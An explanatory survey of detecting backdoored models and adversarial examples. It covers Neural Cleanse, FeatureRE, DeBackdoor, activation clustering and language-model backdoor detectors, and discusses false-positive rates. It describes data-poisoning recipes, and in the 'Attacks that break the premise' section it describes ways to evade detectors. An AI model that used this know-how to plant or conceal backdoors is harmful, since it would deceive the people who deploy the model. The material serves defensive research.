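# Detecting prediction-only attacks on neural networks from anomalies in weights, neuron activations and distance to target classes

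## What a prediction-only attack is and how a detector is judged

A prediction-only attack on a neural network changes the network's output without trying to control any explanation that accompanies it. The attacker may plant a hidden behaviour in the model (a backdoor or trojan), or may leave the model unchanged and alter an input so that the model misclassifies it (an adversarial example). Detectors for both look for statistical anomalies: a class that inputs reach after unusually small changes, activations that form a separate group, or weights that differ from those of clean models. Clean models and ordinary inputs sometimes show the same anomalies, so every such detector makes errors. Its value depends on how many it makes on the models or inputs that people give it in practice.

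### Classifiers, weights and activations

Most of this research concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list; the class with the highest probability is the prediction. Inside a neural network the computation runs through layers. In the notation of Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, layer *i* computes

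a(i) = φ( w(i) · a(i−1) + b(i) ),

where a(0) is the input, w(i) is a matrix of weights, b(i) is a vector of further constants (the biases) and φ is a simple non-linear function. Each number in the vector a(i) is the activation of one neuron.

Training adjusts the weights and biases until the predictions on labelled examples are close to the correct labels. The weights and biases then stay fixed, while activations change with every input. Anyone who has the model file can therefore examine the weights without running the model, but must run it on inputs to see activations. The most revealing activations may appear only on an input that contains the attacker's pattern, which the defender does not know.

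### Backdoors

*BadNets* introduced the backdoor that became standard in later experiments. The victim is a user who pays someone else to train a network, or downloads a trained one, and checks its accuracy on a set of validation images before accepting it. The attacker must keep accuracy on clean images high enough to pass that check, while making the network give a wrong output for any image with a chosen pattern, called the trigger. If the attacker wants one particular output, that output is called the target class.

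Gu and colleagues met both conditions by poisoning the training set. They copied some of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, changed the copies' labels and trained the network on the result. For traffic signs they used 8,612 American images in three broad classes (stop, speed limit, warning) and three triggers about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored networks labelled stop signs as speed-limit signs 90.3% of the time when the trigger was a yellow square, 94.2% for a picture of a bomb and 93.7% for a flower. These figures are attack success rates, the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled a photograph of it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

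Average accuracy on clean images was 90.0% for the honest network and 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% for the three backdoored ones, so a check of the average would have passed the backdoored networks or come close. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the target class, fell further, from 88.3% to 82.9% with the yellow square and to 76.3% with the bomb. A user with an honest network for comparison might have noticed this drop. The difference was much smaller in the same team's experiments on handwritten digits. With a single bright pixel as the trigger, the error rate on clean images was at most 0.17% higher than the honest network's.

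One of the traffic-sign networks also had three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was present. Activation-based detectors look for this kind of trace. Gu and colleagues found these groups by comparing clean images with triggered ones, which a defender without the trigger cannot do.

### Adversarial examples

An attacker can create an adversarial example without access to training. Given an input x and a classifier f, the attacker looks for the smallest change δ that makes f(x + δ) either any wrong class or a particular one. In the original digital version, the change can be too faint for a person to see.

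Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to real road signs in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. A car's camera captures a sign from many distances and angles, so they searched for one change that would work across many photographs and simulated distortions of the same sign, and they confined it to patches on the sign's surface. This produced black and white stickers that resembled graffiti. A classifier trained without tampering labelled the stickered stop sign "Speed Limit 45" in 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the video frames from a moving vehicle.

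The classifier that Eykholt and colleagues attacked received images already cropped to the sign. A car more plausibly uses an object detector, which must first find the sign in the scene, and they cite experiments in which adversarial road signs failed against the object detectors of the time. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same point but adds that other attacks do work on such systems. The Post-it backdoor, by contrast, was in a full detection network.

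In both demonstrations, a sticker makes the network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The adversarial sticker has to exploit a weakness the network already has, so designing it requires optimisation. A backdoor attacker creates the weakness and can choose almost any trigger. A backdoored model's weights therefore contain evidence of the attack even when no trigger is present. An adversarial example targets an ordinary model, so inspecting the model for tampering finds nothing, and the defender has to rely on the input and the model's response to it.

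### Where the term comes from

The term "prediction-only attack" comes from *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), a 2024 survey by Noppel and Wressnegger of attacks on post-hoc explanations, such as heatmaps that mark the pixels that mattered most to a prediction. They sorted attacks by whether the attacker alters, preserves or ignores the prediction and the explanation. A prediction-only attack alters the prediction and ignores the explanation, and they list adversarial examples and backdoors as the two instances. They used the term to distinguish these attacks from explanation-aware attacks, which also manipulate or deliberately preserve the explanation.

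In the same survey, Noppel and Wressnegger describe three signals by which the detection literature can be grouped. They write that existing methods for checking a model before deployment identify anomalies in weight distributions or neuron activation, or measure distances to potential target classes. For distance, they cite Neural Cleanse (2019), which estimates how large a change would push every input into a given class. For activation, they cite a 2019 method by Chen and colleagues that clusters activations.

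The grouping is loose, especially for weights. One of the two papers cited there, *Detection of Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks via Cost of Sample Classification* (Gao, Chen and Zhang, 2019), refers in its title to the cost of classifying samples, not to weights. The other, *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021), presents a way to repair models. The method slightly rescales the weights and biases of neurons, choosing the changes that most reduce accuracy on clean images. Backdoored networks lose accuracy sooner than clean ones under these changes, and most of their errors fall into the target class even though no trigger is present. The method then removes the most sensitive neurons. With 500 clean images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it reduced the average attack success rate over six attacks by 96.44 percentage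 points and accuracy by 1.47. It produces a pruned network but does not determine whether the original had a backdoor. The sensitivity that Wu and Wang discovered could serve as a detection signal, but it describes how a network responds to perturbation, not how its weights are distributed.

The three signals describe only roughly what a method measures, and they don't specify what the defender must have in order to measure it.

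### What a defender can inspect

A detector can examine **a finished model** to determine whether it contains a backdoor. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) defines this task as deciding whether someone poisoned the training data, given the trained parameters and some additional clean samples. An organisation that downloads a model is usually in this position, which is why TrojAI, a research programme of the American intelligence agency IARPA, concentrated on it. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains that users of third-party models often have little or no view of the original training data.

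Detectors in this setting differ in what they require. In *Neural Clense*, a set of slides on Neural Cleanse, Wang assumes that the defender has correctly labelled samples and computing power but none of the attacker's poisoned samples. The detector must also identify the target class and the trigger, as well as decide whether the network is backdoored. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, need only one clean sample per class and say that Neural Cleanse requires many. *MM-BD* (2022) describes a detector that uses neither clean samples nor clean models. Other methods examine only the weights but compare them with those of reference models, which the defender knows to be clean or backdoored. In TrojAI, weight analysis worked best on smaller models for which such reference sets existed, and a defender with a single unusual model may have no comparable ones.

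A defender who has the training data can search it for poisoned examples. Having the data is never worse than having only the model, as Pichler and colleagues point out, because the defender can train a model on the data and apply any model detector to that model. But the search requires the data that the attacker poisoned, and someone who downloads a trained network rarely receives it. TrojAI did not cover the search for poisoned data.

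**A single input.** The defender can also use a model that may contain a backdoor and test each input as it arrives. This requires running the model and having some idea of how it responds to normal inputs, but doesn't always require its weights. STRIP, an early method, overlays other images on the incoming one. This makes the prediction for an ordinary image uncertain, but a trigger tends to survive the overlay and keep the prediction the same. Testing inputs is also a natural way to look for adversarial examples, since they don't modify the model.

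*SpecGuard* (2026) detects when a backdoor fires in a language model. It uses a technique for faster text generation in which a small draft model proposes the next words and the large model accepts or rejects them. When a backdoor fires, the large model departs from what a clean draft model proposes, so the acceptance rate drops. In the main experiments, only 0.0–0.3% of triggered queries had acceptance rates in the normal range. False alarms come mainly from clean queries with low acceptance rates, mostly those with short answers. The defender also needs a draft model they can trust. If the draft model has learned the same backdoor, the two models agree on the malicious text, and the drop in acceptance rate can vanish or reverse.

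### True and false positive rates

Two rates describe a detector's performance. The true positive rate is the share of manipulated items that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean items that it flags. Most detectors compute a score for each item and flag those above some threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold gives the ROC curve. The area under it, the ROC AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen manipulated item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. ROC AUC is convenient for comparing methods because it doesn't depend on a particular threshold, but using a detector in practice requires choosing one, usually without backdoored examples to calibrate it on.

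A detector can have a high ROC AUC and still be useless at the threshold a reasonable person would pick. In *UMD* (2023), for example, one simplified variant of the paper's detector flagged every attacked classifier and every clean one at a threshold meant to produce 5% false positives, and did the same at a threshold meant for 1%. An even stricter threshold might have separated the two groups well, but a defender could not know that threshold in advance.

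A nominal false-alarm rate of 5% is common. *MM-BD* uses it and reports that Neural Cleanse does too. The actual rate matches only if the method estimates normal variation accurately, and on a ten-class problem *MM-BD* has just nine numbers from which to estimate it. *SecurityNet* (2023) tested detectors on public models that are supposedly free of backdoors. Neural Cleanse flagged 20.9% of the CIFAR-10 models and 13.7% of the models for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. STRIP and another input filter, NEO, flagged none. A detector that never raises an alarm would also have flagged none, so this result doesn't show that STRIP and NEO can detect backdoors.

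A false positive rate is also specific to the models it was measured on. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a weight-based score whose published rate came entirely from models with one training recipe. Two of six clean models then exceeded the threshold, by 5% and 6%, and both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the step size of the weight updates). Rescaling the weight changes to a common size before comparison removed both false alarms and kept every detection among the 50 suspect models in that run. Zero alarms in six clean models is still weak evidence of a low false positive rate, because a detector with an actual rate of 39% would produce that result about one time in twenty.

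Many papers give no false-alarm rate. Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all papers on defences report results only on backdoored models. Defining a false alarm is also complicated, because TrojAI found that clean models can develop "natural" trojans. These are shortcuts learned from ordinary data, such as an association between cows and grass, that an attacker could exploit like a planted trigger. A detector that flags such a model may have found a real vulnerability, even though nobody planted it.

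### Base rates

Suppose an organisation screens 1,000 models, 10 of which contain a backdoor, with a detector that has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. On average, it flags 9.5 of the 10 backdoored models and 49.5 of the 990 clean ones. Of these 59 flagged models, about 16% contain a backdoor.

The general formula, with p for the share of backdoored models (the base rate), is

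share of alarms that are right = p × TPR / ( p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR ).

All values below assume a true positive rate of 95%. The last column uses the false positive rate that *SecurityNet* measured for Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 models.

| Share of models with a backdoor | Alarms that are right, FPR 0.5% | FPR 5% | FPR 20.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66% | 16% | 4% |
| 10% | 95% | 68% | 34% |
| 50% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

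Experiments often use roughly equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, as in the bottom row. The formal risk measure of Pichler and colleagues also assumes a prior probability of one half. Equal weighting is useful because it gives a detector that never raises an alarm a risk of 50%. In the population of 1,000 models, that detector would be wrong only 10 times, against 50 for the detector in the example, so overall accuracy is a poor guide when backdoors are rare.

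This problem arose in computer security long before it arose in backdoor detection. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a paper on malicious commands, illustrates it with Axelsson's example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test with a 1% false positive rate. Even if the test never misses a case, about 99% of positive results come from healthy people. The paper's own system raised far more false alarms than expected for the same reason. The paper recommends having human analysts review the alarms, because a stricter threshold would miss real attacks.

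That advice suits model screening better than input screening. Fifty-nine suspect models are few enough to examine, and the 941 that pass contain 0.5 backdoored models on average, so a pass lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.05%. But a service that screens a million queries a day at a false positive rate of 1% gets about 10,000 false alarms. Alarms on models are also easier to check when the method proposes a candidate trigger, because an analyst can add it to clean inputs and see whether the predictions change.

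## Neural Cleanse: measuring the distance to each possible target class

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) takes a trained classifier and searches for the smallest change that would make it classify images from all other classes as one given class. It repeats this search, known as trigger inversion, to get a candidate trigger for every class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the rest, that class is the suspected target, and the change approximates the attacker's trigger.

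### Why a backdoor shortens the distance

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each class. Adversarial examples show that a very small change can move a single photograph of a stop sign into the speed-limit region. Moving every photograph there with the same change is harder, because the change has to outweigh the features of each one. A backdoor trigger is such a change, because it works whatever else the image contains.

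Write δ(i) for the size of the smallest change that moves all images into class i, t for the target class and |T| for the size of the trigger. Wang and colleagues expect that

δ(t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(i) for every other class i.

The distance δ(t) cannot exceed |T|, because the trigger moves all images into class t. Neural Cleanse only assumes that |T| is far below the other distances. This requires attackers to keep their triggers small and no ordinary class to lie unusually close to all the others.

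### Searching for a mask and a pattern

Neural Cleanse represents a change by two arrays. The pattern Δ contains a colour for each pixel. The mask m contains a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original: at 0 the pixel stays as it was, and at 1 the pattern overwrites it. Pixel by pixel, the changed image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.

Earlier attacks overwrote a pixel completely or left it alone. The mask allows intermediate values so that the search can adjust it gradually. For a candidate class y, the search minimises

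ℓ( y, f(x′) ) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean images x. Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the network f gives class y a high probability. The term |m| is the L1 norm of the mask, which is the sum of its entries. If every entry is 0 or 1, this equals the number of overwritten pixels. The weight λ determines how much a small mask counts against reliable misclassification.

For each class, the procedure is:

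1. Apply the current mask and pattern to clean images and compute the two terms.
2. Change m and Δ by gradient descent to reduce the total, leaving the network's weights fixed.
3. Adjust λ along the way so that more than 99% of the clean images end up in class y.
4. When the search converges, record |m|.

The recorded sizes can be compared across classes because the 99% requirement means that the changes all work about equally well. But each size is only the smallest that the search found. If gradient descent produces an unnecessarily large mask for the target class, the backdoor can go undetected.

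### The outlier test

The next step is to decide whether one mask is unusually small. Counting standard deviations below the mean would work poorly, because a single tiny mask lowers the mean and inflates the standard deviation, which partly hides it. Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD), which a few extreme values barely affect:

1. Find the median of the mask sizes.
2. Compute the distance of each size from that median. The median of these distances is the MAD.
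3. Multiply the MAD by 1.4826, which makes it an estimate of the standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution.
4. Divide each size's distance from the median by the scaled MAD to get its anomaly index.

The test flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. Unusually large masks don't count, since they belong to classes that are hard to reach.

The authors published the output for one infected traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes. The median size was 64.47 and the scaled MAD was 13.24. Class 33 needed a mask of only 16.12, so its anomaly index was

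(64.47 − 16.12) / 13.24 = 3.65.

The test flagged no other class. The images have 32 × 32 pixels, so the mask for class 33 amounts to 1.6% of the image, compared with 6.3% for the median class.

According to Wang and colleagues, a value with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to be an outlier, and a model with an index above 3 is more than 99.7% likely to be infected. These percentages describe how rarely a single draw from a normal distribution is that extreme, so they don't give the probability of a backdoor, which also depends on how common backdoors are. A scan also uses the smallest of 43 values, which is far more likely to be extreme than a single draw.

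Suppose the 43 sizes in a clean model were independent draws from a normal distribution whose median and spread the defender knew exactly. One draw falls more than two standard deviations below the median with a probability of 2.28%. The probability that at least one of the 43 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0228)^43 ≈ 0.63,

so the test would flag about 63% of clean models. With ten classes the figure is 21%, and with 1,283 classes it is practically 100%.

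None of the clean models in the *Neural Cleanse* experiments reached an index of 2, not even one with 1,283 classes, so their mask sizes cannot have been independent and normally distributed. Wang and colleagues note that the distribution is asymmetric and cannot go below zero, which may leave fewer very small values than a normal curve predicts. The reliability of the threshold of 2 therefore varies between sets of clean models. On public ten-class models, *SecurityNet* measured false positive rates much closer to the calculated 21% than to zero.

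A detector can correct for the number of classes. Under the same assumptions, a false positive rate of 5% over 43 classes requires a threshold of about 3.04, which class 33 would still exceed. *CSO-LLM* (2026), a detector for language models, makes such a correction. It estimates the normal distribution of scores from all classes except the most extreme one, then calculates how often the largest of that many draws would be as extreme as the excluded class's score.

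### Results on clean and infected models

Wang and colleagues tested six infected image classifiers. They trained four with the poisoning method from *BadNets*: one on handwritten digits (MNIST, 10 classes), one on German traffic signs (GTSRB, 43 classes) and two on faces (YouTube Face, with 1,283 people, and PubFig, with 65). The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner that covered roughly 1% of the image.

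The other two were face-recognition networks with 2,622 classes, taken from earlier work on Trojan Attack, a method that doesn't require the original training data. The attacker designs a trigger that strongly excites chosen neurons, then modifies the network so that exciting those neurons produces the target class. The triggers, a square and a watermark, covered 7% of the image. All six backdoors succeeded on more than 97% of triggered images.

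Every infected model had an anomaly index above 3, and every clean counterpart had one below 2. The results held when the search used half of the test images instead of the training set, which matters to a user who downloaded the model without its training data. But the two Trojan Attack models share one clean original, so the experiment covers only five distinct clean networks, too few to establish a low false positive rate.

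The test was less precise about which class was infected. Besides the target, it flagged 23 clean classes in the YouTube Face model and one in one of the Trojan Attack models. Wang and colleagues don't consider this a problem, because these classes are easier to reach than the others and repairing them lowers accuracy by less than 1%. In a clean network, though, any one of those 23 classes would have caused a false alarm.

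In the four *BadNets* models, the reconstructed triggers resembled the real ones and appeared in the same corner. In the traffic-sign model, for example, the mask had a size of 14.7, compared with 16 for the real trigger. In the two Trojan Attack models, the masks had sizes of 311 and 574, compared with about 3,500 for the real triggers, and appeared elsewhere in the image. These models responded to much smaller patterns than the attacker had used, which helps detection but makes the reconstruction a poor guide to the attacker's actual trigger. Wang and colleagues also built an input filter from the neurons that the reconstructed trigger activates. At a false positive rate of 5%, it missed less than 1.63% of triggered images in the *BadNets* models, but 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan Attack models.

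The running time grows with the number of classes. For YouTube Face, the search took 14.6 seconds per class and 5.2 hours in total on one graphics processor. For the larger Trojan Attack models, a full scan could take up to 17 days. Wang and colleagues therefore stopped all searches after a few iterations and completed them only for the 100 classes with the smallest masks, plus 100 random ones to estimate the normal spread. This reduced the time for YouTube Face to 1.3 hours. The target's anomaly index hardly changed (3.92 instead of 3.91), and the number of falsely flagged classes fell to nine.

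### Attacks that break the premise

The simplest way to evade Neural Cleanse is to use a larger trigger. In the traffic-sign model, Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square from 4 × 4 to 16 × 16 pixels, a quarter of the image. Beyond 14 × 14, the target class's mask was about as large as those of clean classes, and its anomaly index fell below 2. The largest trigger Neural Cleanse can detect depends on how hard the clean classes are to reach. It detected triggers covering up to 39% of the image on YouTube Face, but only up to 18% on MNIST. Wang and colleagues point out that people notice large patches more easily, though this helps only where someone looks at the inputs.

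An attacker can also infect many classes, each with its own trigger. The target classes then no longer stand out, because they are part of the distribution that defines what is normal. Suppose 13 of the 43 classes in the traffic-sign output above had masks of size 16 and the other 30 kept their normal spread. The median would fall to about 57 and the scaled MAD would rise to about 24, so each infected class would have an index of about 1.7 and go undetected. In the experiments, detection became very difficult above eight infected classes for traffic signs, three for MNIST, 24 for PubFig and 375 for YouTube Face.

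In these cases, the search still recovered the triggers, and all infected classes had smaller masks than the clean ones. Only the outlier test failed, so an analyst who looked at the reconstructed triggers could still have become suspicious. Several triggers for the same class are less of a problem. With nine white squares in different positions as triggers, one run found only one, but three rounds of detection and repair reduced the success rate of all nine to below 5%.

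A more serious problem arises when the trigger works only on images from one source class, such as stop signs, because Neural Cleanse assumes a short route to the target from every class. A search over all images then has to find a change that also works for the other classes, so the mask is about as large as for a clean class. Wang and colleagues propose searching every pair of source and target classes separately, which succeeded for one such backdoor on MNIST. However, YouTube Face has about 1.64 million pairs, which would take around nine months at 14.6 seconds each. Wang and colleagues suggest a divide-and-conquer search to reduce the computation but did not evaluate it in detail. Testing more pairs also makes it more likely that a clean pair will exceed the threshold.

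Finally, the trigger can be a colour filter or a slight warping of the whole image instead of a patch. A mask and a pattern describe pixels that receive the same new colours in every image, whereas a filter or a warp changes each image differently.

*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a later detector, compares Neural Cleanse's performance across these cases. Most of the numbers come from the paper on another detector, FreeEagle. Each cell gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate. ImageNet-R is a set of 20 classes from the photograph collection ImageNet.

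| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet-R | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, all source classes | 90% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 75% / 0% | 83% / 0% |
| Blended pattern, all source classes | 70% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 68% / 2% | 90% / 0% |
| Filter, all source classes | 13% / 5% | 51% / 5% | 23% / 5% | 32% / 2% |
| Patch, one source class | 7% / 5% | 21% / 5% | 0% / 0% | 23% / 5% |
| Blended pattern, one source class | 2% / 4% | 33% / 5% | 0% / 0% | 13% / 5% |
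| Filter, one source class | 2% / 5% | 4% / 5% | 0% / 0% | 28% / 2% |

Neural Cleanse detects most patches that work on all classes. It also detects blended patterns, even though these faint images cover the whole picture. It misses most filters, and for triggers limited to one source class it often does no better than chance. The false positive rates are lower than those in *SecurityNet*, but the two sets may not be comparable. No method in the full comparison exceeds 5%, which suggests that the experimenters set the thresholds to stay within that limit.

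Other difficult cases include triggers made of several parts (*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey) and triggers that look like ordinary data (Reese and colleagues). Reese and colleagues still found inversion quite effective in conditions that more than half of the TrojAI datasets met.

### Searching in feature space

*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) introduces FeatureRE, a method that addresses triggers that aren't fixed patterns of pixels. Wang, Mei and colleagues argue that the trigger's effect is more uniform inside the network than in the image. A warp, for example, changes different pixels in every image, but the network has to detect it in all of them and give them the same class. In backdoored CIFAR-10 models, the neurons most involved in the backdoor had similar activations for most triggered images, whatever the images showed.

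The method divides the network in two. Part A turns an image into the activations of the last convolutional layer, and part B turns those activations into a prediction. FeatureRE then searches for a mask m over activations instead of pixels, together with a function F that transforms images. A small neural network represents F, so F can be a filter or a warp as well as a patch. For a candidate class y, the search minimises

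ℓ( y, B( (1 − m) · a + m · t ) ),

where a = A(x) are the activations of a clean image and t is the average of the masked activations that F produces. In words, inserting the typical "triggered" activations into any clean image should change its prediction to y.

Without further limits, such a search could succeed on almost any model, so it has three constraints. F must change images only slightly, the masked activations must be nearly the same for all transformed images, and the mask may cover at most 5% of the activations. FeatureRE reports a backdoor if the reconstructed trigger succeeds on more than 80% of images. It doesn't compare classes, so infecting many of them doesn't help an attacker avoid detection. It also searches over pairs of source and target classes.

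Using ten clean images per class, FeatureRE classified 93% of models correctly on average, in test sets where half the models were backdoored. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 98% for *BadNets* patches, 93% for filters, 93% for warps and 95% for triggers that a network generates separately for each image. Four earlier inversion methods reached 93–100% on the patches but only 50–83% on the other three. FeatureRE also classified 90% of models correctly when the attack shifted every class to the next one, so that no class stood out.

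These test sets were small, usually 20 clean and 20 backdoored models, and the results depended on how much Wang, Mei and colleagues allowed F to change images. With a very tight limit, the method found 18 of 20 backdoors with no false alarms. With a loose limit, it found all 20 but also flagged three clean models. They also built an attack against their own detector by adding a training term that mixes the backdoor's features with ordinary ones. Detection accuracy fell to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. The attack also lowered the model's accuracy on clean images from 94.3% to 87.4%, which a user might notice if they know what accuracy to expect.

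### Testing single images with a deliberate perturbation

Xue, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations*, test individual images instead of reconstructing the trigger, partly because reconstruction takes a lot of computation. From 300 clean images they compute one universal perturbation, a faint change that makes the network misclassify most images. They add it to each incoming image and compare the predictions before and after. The prediction usually changes for a clean image, but a trigger tends to keep the image in the target class, so the method flags images whose prediction stays the same.

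This method detected 99.63% of triggered images on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), 99.76% on CIFAR-10 and 99.91% on GTSRB. Detection rates fell as low as 65% when a perturbation was computed for each image separately. Such a perturbation counteracts whatever supports the current prediction, which in a triggered image is the trigger. The universal perturbation is computed from clean images and mostly leaves the trigger intact.

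The false positive rates were 9.3% on Fashion-MNIST, 10.2% on CIFAR-10 and 1.2% on GTSRB, possibly because the perturbation pushes nearly all images into a single class and images already in that class keep their label. That would affect about a tenth of the images in a balanced set with ten classes, and a smaller share in GTSRB, which has 43. In a backdoored model, that class could well be the target, since it is the easiest to reach.

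Xue and colleagues also treat one unchanged prediction as evidence that the model contains a backdoor. These false positive rates are too high for a single image to support that conclusion. STRIP, the filter that overlays other images, detected 63.4%, 96.3% and 74.0% of triggered images in the same tests. The tests put STRIP at a disadvantage, however, because the triggers were faint and the overlaid images can destroy them.

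### Inversion methods from 2025 and 2026

DeBackdoor also searches for triggers, but it doesn't need gradients or access to the weights. Popovic and colleagues assume that the defender can only run the model and has a few clean images; 32 were enough in their experiments. The defender chooses a general type of trigger, such as a patch, a blended pattern or a warp. The search starts from a random trigger of that type and repeatedly changes it at random. It keeps every change that improves the trigger and sometimes keeps one that makes it worse, but less often as the search goes on. This technique, called simulated annealing, helps the search avoid getting stuck on a trigger that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

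The search needs a score that registers small improvements. The attack success rate is unsuitable, because it changes only when an image switches class. Popovic and colleagues replace it with a smooth version. For each triggered image, let d be the probability of the intended class minus the highest probability of any other class. The score is the average of

1 / (1 + e^(−λd))

over the clean images in use, where λ controls the smoothing. The method searches each class separately and reports a backdoor if the best trigger has a high enough score, with 95% as the standard threshold. Since it doesn't look for an outlier, it can handle models with many infected classes. For triggers limited to one source class, it runs the search on images from that class alone.

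In the same comparison as the table above, DeBackdoor detected 74–100% of backdoored models in every setting, with false positive rates of at most 4%. For filters with one source class, it detected all backdoored CIFAR-10 models, while Neural Cleanse detected 2%. It also outperformed Neural Cleanse and all 39 competition entries on the models from the public Trojan Detection Challenge. Its ROC AUC there was 1.0 for every dataset and trigger type except patches on MNIST, where it was 0.9. Some of those patches measured 10 × 10 pixels on 28 × 28 images, which is large enough to redraw the digit, so the search also found successful "triggers" in clean models. DeBackdoor therefore needs a limit on trigger size, and the defender has to choose this limit without knowing the attacker's trigger.

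The defender must also guess the type of trigger. Popovic and colleagues compare their method to antivirus software, which may miss an attack that isn't on its list. The method got a perfect result in their test on warping attacks, but the search used the same family of warps and the same range of grid sizes as the original attack paper. The result therefore shows how well the method works when the defender already knows the kind of attack. The general patch search did detect some unfamiliar attacks, including one that uses a network to generate a trigger for each input.

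Again, a good ROC AUC doesn't guarantee a usable threshold. DeBackdoor separated clean and backdoored models perfectly for LIRA, an attack that uses nearly invisible noise. But in the version of LIRA that gives each source class a different target, backdoored traffic-sign models scored only 59.3% on average, against 10.2% for clean ones. With that average, more than a third of the backdoored models must have scored below the standard threshold of 95% and gone undetected.

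On a traffic-sign model with 43 classes, the search for patches takes about a minute per target class, or about 43 minutes in total. Searching all pairs of source and target classes takes about 30 hours unless the defender runs searches in parallel.

*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) applies inversion to CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. The attacker is a service that adapts the model to a customer's classes by tuning the text prompts. The defender has the weights, a list of possible target classes and about 1,000 unlabelled images, which need not resemble the customer's data. Whereas Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest change that achieves a fixed success rate, *CLIP-Inspector* limits how much any pixel may change and measures how strongly the best trigger within that limit favours each class. This makes it better suited to finding faint changes spread over the whole image,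 which a penalty on the number of changed pixels discourages. It still relies on an outlier test across classes, so an attacker could weaken it, as with Neural Cleanse, by infecting many classes.

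## Neuron activations: clustering the training data and stimulating single neurons

A poisoned training set already contains many triggered examples, all labeled as the target class, so a defender who has the set can look for these examples rather than reconstruct the trigger. Detectors for this setting train a network on the suspect data, record each example's activations, and look within each class for a group that differs from the rest. A defender who has only the trained model can instead change activations directly and observe the output, as ABS does one neuron at a time.

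### Activation clustering

A backdoored network may put a clean speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a trigger in the same class, but for different reasons. It responds to the features of a speed-limit sign in one image, and to the features of a stop sign plus the trigger in the other. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, expected this difference to appear in the last hidden layer, just before the output. Their procedure is:

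1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through it and keep the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Sort the activation vectors by class.
4. Within each class, reduce every vector to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which re-expresses the data as a few statistically independent signals.
5. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places two centres so that the points lie as close as possible to the nearer one.
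6. Decide whether either cluster consists of poisoned examples.

The reduction in step 4 is necessary because distances between points become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. Six or fourteen components worked about as well as ten. Step 6 is necessary because k-means returns two clusters for every class, including clean ones.

Chen and colleagues propose three tests for that last step. The one that requires the least computation compares the sizes of the clusters. Clean classes tend to split fairly evenly, whereas in a poisoned class the smaller cluster contains roughly the poisoned share. A small cluster is therefore suspicious, provided the defender can set an upper limit on how much of a class an attacker could have poisoned.

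Another test uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its cluster and b its average distance to the points in the other cluster. The score is the average of

(b − a) / max(a, b)

over all points. It is close to 1 for two compact, distant clusters and close to 0 if the split is arbitrary.

The third test, exclusionary reclassification, trains a new network without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the removed examples. Let l be the number that receive their given label and p the number that receive the most common other label. If l/p is below 1, the test treats the cluster as poisoned. A network that was not trained on the mislabelled stop signs tends to classify them as stop signs, so the test also identifies the source class.

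Chen and colleagues tested the method on MNIST digits, American traffic signs from the LISA dataset, and film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. They poisoned the reviews by adding the made-up signature "travelerthehorse" to the end of positive reviews and labelling them negative. With 10% of each MNIST class poisoned, the clusters correctly separated clean from poisoned images in 99.97% of cases, compared with 58.6% when clustering the raw pixels. The separation was perfect for traffic signs at poisoning rates of 15% and 33%, and for reviews at 10%. For traffic signs at 10% or less, the poisoning didn't produce a working backdoor.

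The team also merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with images of 4, 5 and 6. K-means separated the poisoned images from the clean ones with 99.9% accuracy, rather than splitting the class by digit. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to distinguish 4s from 7s but did not need to distinguish 7s from 8s once they had the same label.

These figures show how well the clusters separate poison that is present. Whether a defender can recognise a poisoned class is a separate question, for which Chen and colleagues compared poisoned and clean versions of ten classes:

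| Measure | Poisoned versions | Clean versions |
|---|---|---|
| Reclassification score, l/p | 0–0.13 | 3.54–315.5 |
| Silhouette score | 0.09–0.33 | 0.07–0.11 |
| Share of the class in the smaller cluster | 9–29% | 30–47% |

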